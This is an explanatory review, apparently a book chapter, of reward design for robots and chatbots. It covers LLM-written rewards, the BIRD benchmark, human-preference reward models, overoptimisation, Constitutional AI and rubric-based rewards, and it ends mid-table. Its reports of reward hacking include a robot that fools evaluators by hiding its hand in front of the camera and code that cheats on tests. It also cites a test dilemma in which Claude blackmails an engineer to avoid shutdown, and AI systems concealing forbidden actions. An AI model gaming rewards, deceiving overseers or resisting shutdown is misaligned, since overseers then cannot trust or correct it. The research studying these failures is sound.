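In the cabinet task, which looks like LEARN-Opt's clearest win over Eureka, people had already told the model what counts as success. In their description of the robot, the drawer counts as open when its joint position exceeds 0.35, the same threshold the hand-written metric uses, so the model only had to turn that sentence into code. Eureka received the simulator's source code instead, and Cardenoso and Caarls attribute its low score to the gap between that code and the objective.

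### Recognising success and formulating it

The shortcuts in Gran Turismo are a good test of the objection in *REvolve*. GT Sophy's designers had already written a penalty for leaving the track, but a measure of collision time misses shortcuts, so anyone who relies on it has to think of them separately. Someone who knows racing can see that an agent cutting a corner is cheating, even if they hadn't thought of shortcuts beforehand. Recognising good behaviour can therefore be easier than specifying it, because nobody has to foresee every way of going wrong. Ma and colleagues also asked their system for an agent that races in reverse and one that drifts as much as possible. They had no existing agent to copy, and one search for each satisfied the people who watched, though Ma and colleagues could not say how close the agents were to the best possible.

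Writing F by hand can take less work than watching policies and comparing them. For the running humanoid, the hand-written F is a single short formula, and the policies people selected beat the ones it selected only about 60% of the time, judging by the Elo ratings. A designer who just wants a fast robot might reasonably prefer the formula to 1,400 comparisons. For driving, the hand-written F needs ten constants and still leaves out smooth steering, so the comparisons seem more worthwhile.

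A judge can also assess only the behaviour it is shown. The people in Hazra and colleagues' study watched at most 40 seconds of driving at a time, and the model judging Gran Turismo received no more than the first of four laps. An agent that drives cleanly on the first lap and rams its rivals on the last could win every comparison. Somebody chose where the video stops, so that choice is now part of the specification.

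The rule about four tyres is in the prompts, where anyone who disagrees with it can change it. The prompts don't specify how much contact between cars is acceptable, so the judge decides this separately in each comparison. If it is too lenient, people can find out only by watching races themselves or by measuring contact, as Ma and colleagues did with limits taken from GT Sophy.

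## Testing whether better reward search gives the intended behaviour

Eureka, REvolve, RDA and similar systems were tested separately, on different robots and with different language models and learning algorithms. Their results therefore can't show which system designs the best rewards, let alone whether robots trained with its rewards behave as people wanted. A team from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic studied both questions in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026.

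### Fourteen methods in one loop

The team built a benchmark called BIRD around the loop of proposing, testing and revising rewards that most of these systems share. BIRD describes each method in a short settings file with an entry for each choice in the loop. Eureka and RDA, for example, score policies differently but both keep the single best candidate, so in BIRD they run the same selection code. This removes accidental differences, such as how each program breaks a tie. BIRD covers 14 published methods this way, and a researcher can change one setting without changing the others.

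The team compared six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks from four suites. Ten are tabletop tasks for a robot arm from Meta-World, and five involve simple moving robots from Gym MuJoCo. Four are from *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot arm cares for a patient. The last two are walking and crawling, from *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza and colleagues, 2024). For every method except CARD, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight rewards in each of five rounds, so each search trained 40 policies. Within a suite, every method used the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training per policy. CARD writes one reward per round, so it used about a tenth as much training in total.

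REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. In these tests, REvolve ranked its candidates by the benchmark's own measure instead of using its human judges. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin, and later rounds added less and less. The team suspects that most later revisions only adjust the weights of existing terms.

They also measured how closely the generated rewards resembled the reference reward, which comes with each task but is hidden from the language model. Their distance measure ignores potential-based shaping and gives 0 for two rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference, and further rounds did not bring them closer. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose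 in ten. Rewards closer to the reference did not produce better scores either. The search thus improves a policy's score without recovering whatever else the designers put into the reference reward.

### Four choices out of thirty

To find out which parts of these methods matter, the BIRD team tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied. They used nine tasks and five runs of each combination. Only four choices clearly helped:

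- showing the language model a history of four turns;
- giving it feedback in summarised form;
- evaluating the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy;
- using task success to rank the candidates.

The last of these alters the fitness function F but not the search. Separate feedback on each part of the reward, a central feature of Eureka, showed no clear benefit. Giving the model the environment's source code or tips on writing rewards showed no clear benefit either.

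With only nine tasks, the test could easily have missed small benefits. Among 30 choices, about one would look helpful by chance. None of the nine tasks came from Assistax or HumanoidBench, where scores and human judgments turned out to differ most, so the test can't show which choices help there.

### How far a judge can replace F

The team then built ERA-U by starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not mastered. ERA-U differs from RDA in five ways. The language model describes the idea behind a reward before it writes the code. The search evaluates the policy from its best point in training. The vision-language judge scores each policy twice on a continuous scale, and it receives simulator data as well as images. The search also keeps its current best reward until a new one beats it.

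ERA-S and ERA-U differ only in how they rank the candidates. ERA-U uses the judge's completion rating, while ERA-S uses the reference reward or, on Meta-World, the benchmark's record of success or failure. Both pass the judge's feedback to the model that writes the rewards.

In a Bradley–Terry ranking over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. Leaving out every task used during development did not change those places. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. It is less clear whether ERA-U beat REvolve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ranks ERA-U second overall but elsewhere says it outranks supervised methods except REvolve, so the two were probably close.

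This is good evidence that a judge can take over ranking candidates without ruining the results. ERA-U had no access to F during search, yet it did better than most methods that used F or the reference reward. But nearly half the tasks come from Meta-World, where a camera can usually show whether the arm has opened the drawer or pressed the button. The ranking of methods is also based only on which run scored higher, so it doesn't show how much performance ERA-U lost.

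ERA-U's design also still depended on F. The judge ranked the rewards within each search, but the team compared the 24 configurations by their task success on the benchmark. This moved F up a level, from choosing rewards to choosing the method for choosing them. The change saves work, because measures of success on four tasks helped produce a method that also did well on others. A user with a new task could run ERA-U without writing F. But the comparison of configurations can't show whether the robot will behave as that user intends, since it is based on benchmark scores.

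### What two people saw

To check the scores against human judgment, two members of the BIRD team rated 257 clips, each showing one attempt by a trained robot. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. They rated completion (whether the robot achieved the task) on a five-point scale. For 214 clips, they also rated naturalness (whether the robot did the task in the way they expected).

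The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation shows how similarly the two measures rank the clips.

| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

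The correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench are both low, but for opposite reasons. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark did. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place, so the benchmark is probably the better guide. On HumanoidBench, people gave much lower ratings than the benchmark did, because it rewards upright, forward movement that they did not regard as walking or crawling. Here the human ratings are probably the better guide.

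The two raters agreed more about completion (correlation 0.83) than about naturalness (0.54). This is thin evidence for the team's conclusion that naturalness is hard to agree on, because the figures come from 24 and 17 clips that both people rated, and the average gap between their scores was slightly smaller for naturalness than for completion (0.49 against 0.58 steps on the scale). Agreement also seems to depend on the robot. On HumanoidBench, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters had high confidence in all 73, compared with only 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax.

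Success and naturalness usually went together. Of the 75 clips that people rated high on completion, 11 had low naturalness ratings.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong movement

Nine of the 67 policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% on the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed wildly. To check whether this happened only with reinforcement learning, the team wrote two policies by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned a reference reward comparable to that of the learned policies.

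The formulas in *HumanoidBench* help to explain this. The walking reward for each step is

R = height × upright × effort × speed,

where each factor is at most 1. The first two are highest when the head is at least 1.65 metres up and the torso is vertical, and the last when the robot moves at 1 metre per second or faster. The effort factor favours gentle use of the motors, but it never falls below 0.8. A robot that stays upright at full speed while straining every motor can therefore collect 800 points over 1,000 steps, and the benchmark counts 700 as success. No term describes how the legs should move.

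The crawling reward is a sum, so a robot can make up for one missing part with the others. While it is in the tunnel, the robot gets up to 0.25 for staying low, 0.25 for holding its body at the right angle, 0.1 for low effort and 0.4 for speed. A robot that adopts the right posture without moving forward can collect up to 600 points, which is 86% of the success mark. This is probably why rocking in place scored so well.

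Hopping backwards is harder to explain. The benchmark's documentation defines forward speed relative to the robot's body, so a robot that hops backwards should score low. Its high score suggests that the code measures speed along a fixed direction, whichever way the robot faces. If so, the documentation describes the intended goal better than the code does.

The scratching task in Assistax has a different weakness, which is that a policy can earn a good reference reward even if it presses far too hard. The robot should press on the patient's arm with 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object, while moving the tool, but one policy with a good reference reward pressed with over 3,000 newtons at one point. For comparison, DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, limits brief impacts from industrial robots to 300 newtons on the upper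 arm and 320 on the lower arm.

In *Assistax*, the scratching reward depends on force through the factor

(f/3) × exp(−f/3),

where f is the force in newtons. This is 0 with no contact, reaches its maximum of 0.37 at 3 newtons, and falls to 0.27 at 6. At 3,000 it is practically 0 again, but it never becomes negative. Crushing the arm for one step thus costs the robot no more of this reward than failing to touch it for one step. The simulator models the robot and the patient as rigid shapes, which may exaggerate short peaks in force, but the reward would treat a real peak in the same way.

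Hinckeldey and colleagues had written a separate reward for patients' preferences, which by default favours forces between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons. The scratching policy scored poorly on it. This reward could therefore have exposed some of the problem, but the search wasn't using it.

### Forces that a camera doesn't show

Correcting the reference reward would not help a search that relies on a judge that can't see the relevant quantity. In Assistax, the patient's simulated arm is rigid and doesn't dent under pressure, so a gentle scratch may look much like a dangerous one. The human raters had this problem, and the BIRD team expect vision-language judges to have it too.

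Independent tests support them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on recordings of 2,197 attempts by robot arms, asking whether each attempt had succeeded. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to report success, much as the human raters overrated the Assistax robots. More reasoning did not correct this bias. Cropping the video to the relevant part of the scene raised the best model's accuracy by about two percentage points.

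The tests did not include Opus 5, the judge in BIRD. The models also saw only images, although some of the original recordings included force measurements. A judge given those measurements might do much better. In Assistax the robot already receives the contact force as an input, so a program could pass the same number to the judge, but somebody has to realise that the judge needs it.

The BIRD team's judge had been scoring some clips in which the camera angle hid the result of the task. People noticed this when they looked at the clips, and the team rendered those clips again from better angles.

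Even with a clear view, the judge seems to have trouble rating good policies. On clips with high benchmark scores, its completion ratings differed from those scores by an average of about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. If the judge can't tell a good policy from a slightly better one, that could limit how far a method like ERA-U can improve. However, this comparison treats the benchmark score as correct, so the judge's average difference would also increase if it rightly gave a low rating to a robot that reached a high score by flailing.

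### Descriptions that are wrong or leave out the manner

The BIRD team found inaccurate task descriptions in their own benchmark, so some of the problems existed before anyone trained or judged a policy. A more accurate judge would not solve this, because it would apply the wrong descriptions more consistently.

A description can also be accurate but incomplete. *HumanoidBench* states the objective of its walking task as keeping a forward speed close to 1 metre per second without falling. People assume that walking means stepping forwards with one foot after the other, so they may not think to write this down.

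Adding a sentence about the gait to the description would help ERA-U because both the model that writes the rewards and the judge that ranks them would receive it. In ERA-S, the new sentence could improve the proposed rewards and the judge's feedback, but the reference reward would still determine the ranking. If a flailing robot scored higher on the reference reward than one that walked properly, ERA-S would keep the reward that the flailing robot was trained on. People would then have to change the reference reward as well as the description.

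### Whether stronger search would widen the gap

The BIRD team hypothesise that the gap between benchmark scores and naturalness will widen as reward design methods become stronger, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The reasoning is plausible and resembles Krakovna and colleagues' point about stronger learning algorithms. But the BIRD study did not compare weaker and stronger versions of the same search, so it doesn't test the hypothesis directly.

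The ratings it did collect give mixed support. On Meta-World, naturalness ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with benchmark scores, so higher-scoring robots generally moved more naturally. On HumanoidBench, almost every robot received the lowest naturalness rating, whatever its score. A stronger search there would widen the gap between score and naturalness if it raised scores without improving movement.

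The learning algorithm may also be responsible for some of the flailing. BIRD trained its humanoids with a fast algorithm called FastTD3. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained another humanoid robot with two algorithms on the same reward. The robot walked naturally with PPO, but with FastTD3 its arm movements were too abrupt for the policy to be used on a real robot. Under stronger penalties, it walked smoothly with FastTD3 but too slowly with PPO. This is the overfitting of rewards to algorithms that Booth and colleagues described.

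Earlier work on HumanoidBench offers some hope that high scores and natural movement can go together. In *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) used a planner that needs no training and chooses actions by looking ahead in the simulator. With the benchmark's own rewards, the planner also produced unrealistic behaviour. In a box-pushing task, the robot reached the target quickly but ended up in postures from which it could not recover. Meser and colleagues then added reward terms by hand for posture, balance, the direction the robot faces and the strength of its movements. On the three tasks they reported, the robot moved more realistically and also scored higher on the original benchmark. A stronger reward search might find similar terms by itself if they raise the score, but otherwise nothing in the search would favour keeping them.

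A panel of two team members is too small to establish how natural people in general would find these robots. Its size matters less for the claim that the benchmark gives high scores to behaviour nobody would call walking, since one high-scoring robot that hops backwards is enough to show that.

Testing the hypothesis would take a different experiment, in which researchers run the same search with increasing numbers of candidates or with better language models, while keeping the task descriptions and the benchmark fixed. People from outside the team, who did not know which search had produced each clip, would then rate how natural the robots' movement looked. If naturalness kept pace with the benchmark scores on tasks whose descriptions don't say how the robot should move, that would count strongly against the hypothesis. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a second learning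 algorithm, because otherwise they could mistake a peculiarity of FastTD3 for an effect of stronger search.

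## Rewards learned from human preferences and from written principles

In REvolve, people's choices ranked the finished policies, but GPT-4 wrote the rewards. People's choices can also produce the reward. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict which of two pieces of behaviour a person would prefer, and reinforcement learning then maximises the score the network gives. AI companies have trained chatbots this way because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer.

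### From choices to a score

Earlier researchers had tried the idea on simpler problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work for large neural networks and much more complex behaviour. In their system, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to compare them. The reward model assigns a reward to every step of both clips. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals, the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is

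P(1 beats 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model that ranked the racing agents in Gran Turismo, with exp(R) as the strength of a clip.

Suppose the goal is a backflip. In clip 1 the robot tips over backwards, in clip 2 it only hops, and the reward model gives them totals of 2 and 1. The predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. Training reduces the loss by raising the total for the chosen clip relative to the other, and the change is bigger when the model gave that choice a lower probability.

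Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that training of this kind fixes only the differences between scores. A high score therefore means people would probably prefer this behaviour to the alternatives they were shown, which may all have been bad.

### A backflip in 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by answering about 900 of these questions in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. This reward multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended on height and on the robot's other movements. The robot trained on it also flipped, but much less elegantly.

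This is a single anecdote, but comparing clips did save time, and it takes no skill in writing rewards. It isn't clear that people supplied less information, because 900 either-or answers can contain up to 900 bits, while the hand-written reward fits in a few short lines of code.

In its announcement, DeepMind (2017) wrote that the method, which it developed with OpenAI, removes the need to specify a goal in advance. That is a fair description of the backflip, because the researchers did the judging themselves and didn't have to write the goal down. On the standard robot tasks and Atari games, contractors did most of the judging, and somebody had to tell them what to look for.

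### What the contractors were told

For the four-legged "ant", the instructions told contractors to judge first whether the robot was standing upright, and then how fast it moved to the right. The ant trained on their choices did clearly better than one trained on choices a program generated from the benchmark's own reward. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the instruction about standing upright, which worked as reward shaping. For the Atari games, contractors first played the game for five minutes, then received a line or two on what counted as good or bad play. In Enduro, a racing game, the usual instruction was to pass as many cars as possible. A different instruction, to stay level with the other cars, produced an agent that drove alongside them.

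Somebody also has to decide which clips people see and when. Christiano and colleagues trained several copies of the reward model and mostly asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the copies disagreed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. The timing of the comparisons mattered more than how the pairs were chosen. When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, so people have to keep judging as the behaviour changes.

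Two changes to the robot tasks show how much of a specification can sit outside the reward. The original simulators ended an episode when the robot fell over. Christiano and colleagues removed this rule because it gave information about the goal that was supposed to come from people's choices. They also dropped the benchmark's penalty for straining the motors, because motor strain isn't visible in video and a reward model trained on the clips alone would have had little chance of learning the penalty. Assistax had a similar problem, since a camera could not show how hard the robots pressed on a patient's arm.

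The Bradley–Terry formula adds the assumption that people tend to choose the clip that is better by their own standards. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless mistakes by assuming that one answer in ten is random, but this doesn't help when people misjudge what they see. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators preferred those clips, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the reward model's mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

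### Why the true score rises and then falls

A reward model learns from a limited number of human choices, so it misjudges some behaviour even if every choice is correct. Reinforcement learning then tends to find behaviour that the model overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much this harms a language model's answers.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human judgments would have cost too much. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

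They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using a distance d, the square root of a standard quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The average gold score, which starts at zero, closely followed these curves:

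- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down later. Both depend on the reward model. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers raises the true score by 0.83, and picking the best of about 150 raises it by the maximum, 1.00. Picking the best of 60,000 raises it by only 0.66, even though the small reward model's score for that pick is the highest of the three. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

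Random errors alone would not make the true score fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then be about 1 point better than average, because noise accounts for the rest of its lead. Selecting for higher scores therefore still improves the answers, but only by about half as much as the scores rise. For the true score to fall, the errors must grow as the answers become less like those in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then pushes the language model towards answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps.

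Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but in these experiments it had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Real training has no gold score to show when to stop, so people have to check the answers or collect new comparisons.

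Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. They had expected the larger model to exploit the reward model sooner. The result is some evidence against the idea that a stronger learner always does more damage with a flawed reward, but they tried only two sizes. They also warned that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, and today's language models are far more capable than the ones they tested.

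*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a formula for how the amount of preference data limits what optimisation can achieve. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion. If the formula also holds for human choices, developers could estimate before training how many comparisons they need. But Liu and colleagues, who surveyed reward models for reasoning tasks, conclude that many still do badly on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and that accuracy on test comparisons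 may not predict how well a reward model works in training.

The experiments with gold models leave out the kind of failure that the grasping robot showed. The gold model supplies both the labels and the final grade, so behaviour that it wrongly scored highly would count as a success. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. Their curves show how far a reward model drifts from the judgments it learned from, but they don't include any further gap between those judgments and what people want.

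### Sixteen principles and 182,831 comparisons

By 2022, training a chatbot on human feedback typically took tens of thousands of comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) still used human comparisons to teach a chatbot to be helpful, but they had a language model make the comparisons that taught it to be harmless. The language model based its choices on a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

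In the first stage of training, a chatbot that has learned only to be helpful answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies. It criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, and a new model learns from the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each request. Another language model reads the request, both answers and one of 16 principles, and estimates the probability that each answer is better. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the new model using the reward model's scores.

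Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot to be less harmful than one trained entirely on human comparisons, at the same level of helpfulness. But the test favoured the new method, because its crowdworkers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. The crowdworkers who supplied the older training data were not told this, and Bai and colleagues think they often rewarded evasive answers, which taught the older chatbot to be evasive. Part of the improvement therefore came from a better description of the goal, not from replacing people with a model.

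Even so, this is a good argument for writing the goal down. The preference for evasive answers was spread across more individual choices than anyone could read, and correcting it would have meant collecting new ones. With a written constitution, developers can change a sentence and have the model redo the comparisons.

A mistake in a principle also matters more than a crowdworker's mistake in a single comparison, because each of the 16 principles was used to judge about 11,400 comparisons on average. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and suggest that a wider group of people should refine them. They add that because the principles contain so few bits of information, those bits are worth studying carefully. This is close to the view that automation concentrates human specification in fewer choices.

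Besides the principles, people wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests, made all the comparisons about helpfulness, and wrote worked examples to show the model how to do its part.

### What the model adds to the text

Under one of the principles, the model picks the answer that is less harmful and more like what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The principle doesn't specify what such a person would say to someone who wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, so the model has to infer that from what it learned from human writing. When Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the first stage, the harmlessness scores hardly changed. This suggests that the scores in that stage depended mostly on what the model had already learned about harm, and that the principles mainly prompted it to apply that knowledge.

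The feedback model's mistakes therefore become part of the goal. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a chatbot trained on AI feedback is trained toward another model's approximation of human values and inherits that model's biases and blind spots. People can't find these flaws by reading the principles.

Too much training against the reward model also caused the kind of damage that Gao and colleagues had measured. Some chatbots became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests. Others added stock reassurances to most of their replies, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". No single reply like this is clearly wrong, and a judge that compares only two answers at a time can't detect that the same phrase appears in most replies. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage harsh and accusatory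 answers, which seemed to help. In one version of the method, the model reasoned step by step before choosing an answer and nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100%. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60% because more confident labels led to more extreme replies. This limit affects how the chatbot talks to people, but it isn't in the constitution.

### How far a constitution reaches

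Anthropic's current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail the character and values that the company wants its model Claude to have. Its listed authors include several Claude models. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) contrasts its emphasis on judgment in each situation with the earlier version's focus on explicit principles and guardrails. The more a document relies on judgment, the more of the specification comes from the model's interpretation of it. Anthropic's web page for the constitution calls it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and the company aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it.

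No document can mention every situation, so its value depends on how well training based on it carries over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI can do something unethical to reach its goal. In one, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Kutasov and colleagues then gave it further training on different sets of examples:

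| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. This training set resembled the test much less than the others did, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. It also gave the best results on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test scores but made little difference to behaviour elsewhere.

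In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude used the constitution directly, comparing each answer with the relevant part and rewriting the answer to fit. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a version in which Claude revised its answers without the constitution, so some of the difference may come from the rewriting itself.

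They also tried using the reward model from Claude's normal training to select examples of good behaviour in the dilemmas. This worked even worse than the method used for the table's second row, where a language model checked that the AI had behaved well. They think the reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in these situations. Claude's harmlessness training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so the reward model may have failed because the dilemmas were unlike its training data.

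In another experiment, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail. In a smaller version of the experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models given identical training on examples can end up with different values if they first train on documents about different specifications. A written specification can therefore change what a model learns from examples.

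These results are good evidence that a text can influence behaviour in situations it never mentions. But they also relied on models, which expanded the text into millions of words of advice, documents and stories, and on people, who tried many versions of the training data and kept those that did well on tests that people had also designed. This takes a good deal of human work, though much of it need not be repeated for every new situation.

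Seven months later, a different team at Anthropic was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

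The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled experiments, mostly on two older Claude models, and one of their methods generalised badly. Lindsey's remark is a general judgment, not a measurement of how often such training fails, but it is based on experience with newer models in a wider range of situations. Together they suggest that a constitution can influence a model's behaviour well beyond the cases it describes, but that nobody can reliably predict where it won't, so people still have to test for those failures.

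A constitution also doesn't control the other rewards used in training. If a programming exercise gives full marks to code that cheats to pass its tests, the model can learn to cheat there, even if the constitution requires honesty. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in environments that encourage it, and they list making rewards consistent with the constitution as an open problem.

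## Rubrics written and graded by models

Constitutional AI used the same 16 principles for every request, so they could not specify what a good answer to a particular question contains. A rubric does this with a list of weighted criteria for a single prompt, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Developers use rubrics to train language models on open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Often one model writes the rubric and another grades with it.

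### From a checklist to a reward

If criterion k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k.

One dataset of rubrics includes a question from a patient who recently had ankle surgery. The cast is off, and the foot turns red whenever it is on the floor. The table shows shortened versions of five criteria from the question's rubric, with two invented answers.

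| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives gravity and altered circulation as the likely cause | 10 | met | met |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 10 | met | – |
| Advises telling the surgeon | 9 | – | met |
| Reassures the patient without dismissing the risks | 6 | – | met |
| Explains that physical therapy will help | 5 | – | met |
| Reward | 40 | 20/40 = 0.50 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

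The usual training algorithm has the model write 8 or 16 answers to the same prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Here it would favour B, which doesn't mention that rapid swelling or a fever needs urgent attention but makes up for this by meeting three easier criteria.

### How models write the criteria

The example comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, who built rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in three stages:

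1. A model receives the question, a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics, and writes a set of criteria.
2. Other models do the same, and a model merges the sets.
3. A model compares two of the best answers to the question and adds harder criteria that capture what separates an excellent answer from an exceptional one.

The test was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 60.9 after training on rubrics that a single model had written without these aids, and 66.2 with all three stages. Training first on selected answers raised the score to 69.3, above the 67.2 of the much larger GPT-5. HealthBench also adds up points for criteria, so the score can't show whether the answers improved in ways that a checklist misses. But the method saves a lot of human effort, since the model-written rubrics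 for medical prompts average more than 30 criteria each.

People wrote the models' instructions. Li and colleagues chose the sources of the questions, 13 principles for a good rubric, and the prompts for each stage. In one prompt, they call for criteria about cautions and professional referrals whenever a topic involves risk. In another, they instruct the merging model to keep two similar criteria separate unless they mean exactly the same thing, so a response can earn points more than once for a requirement that several models generated.

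They also decided to leave out criteria that subtract points for faults. Including these criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attributed to judges being bad at grading them. Leaving them out is a reasonable response to a weakness in the judge, but it affects every rubric in the dataset.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used these rubrics to separate errors caused by the judge from errors caused by the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between the judge's marks and the panel's comes from the graders.

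On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92%. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the model every 25 steps and identified the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the last check. They then calculated the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected.

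| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
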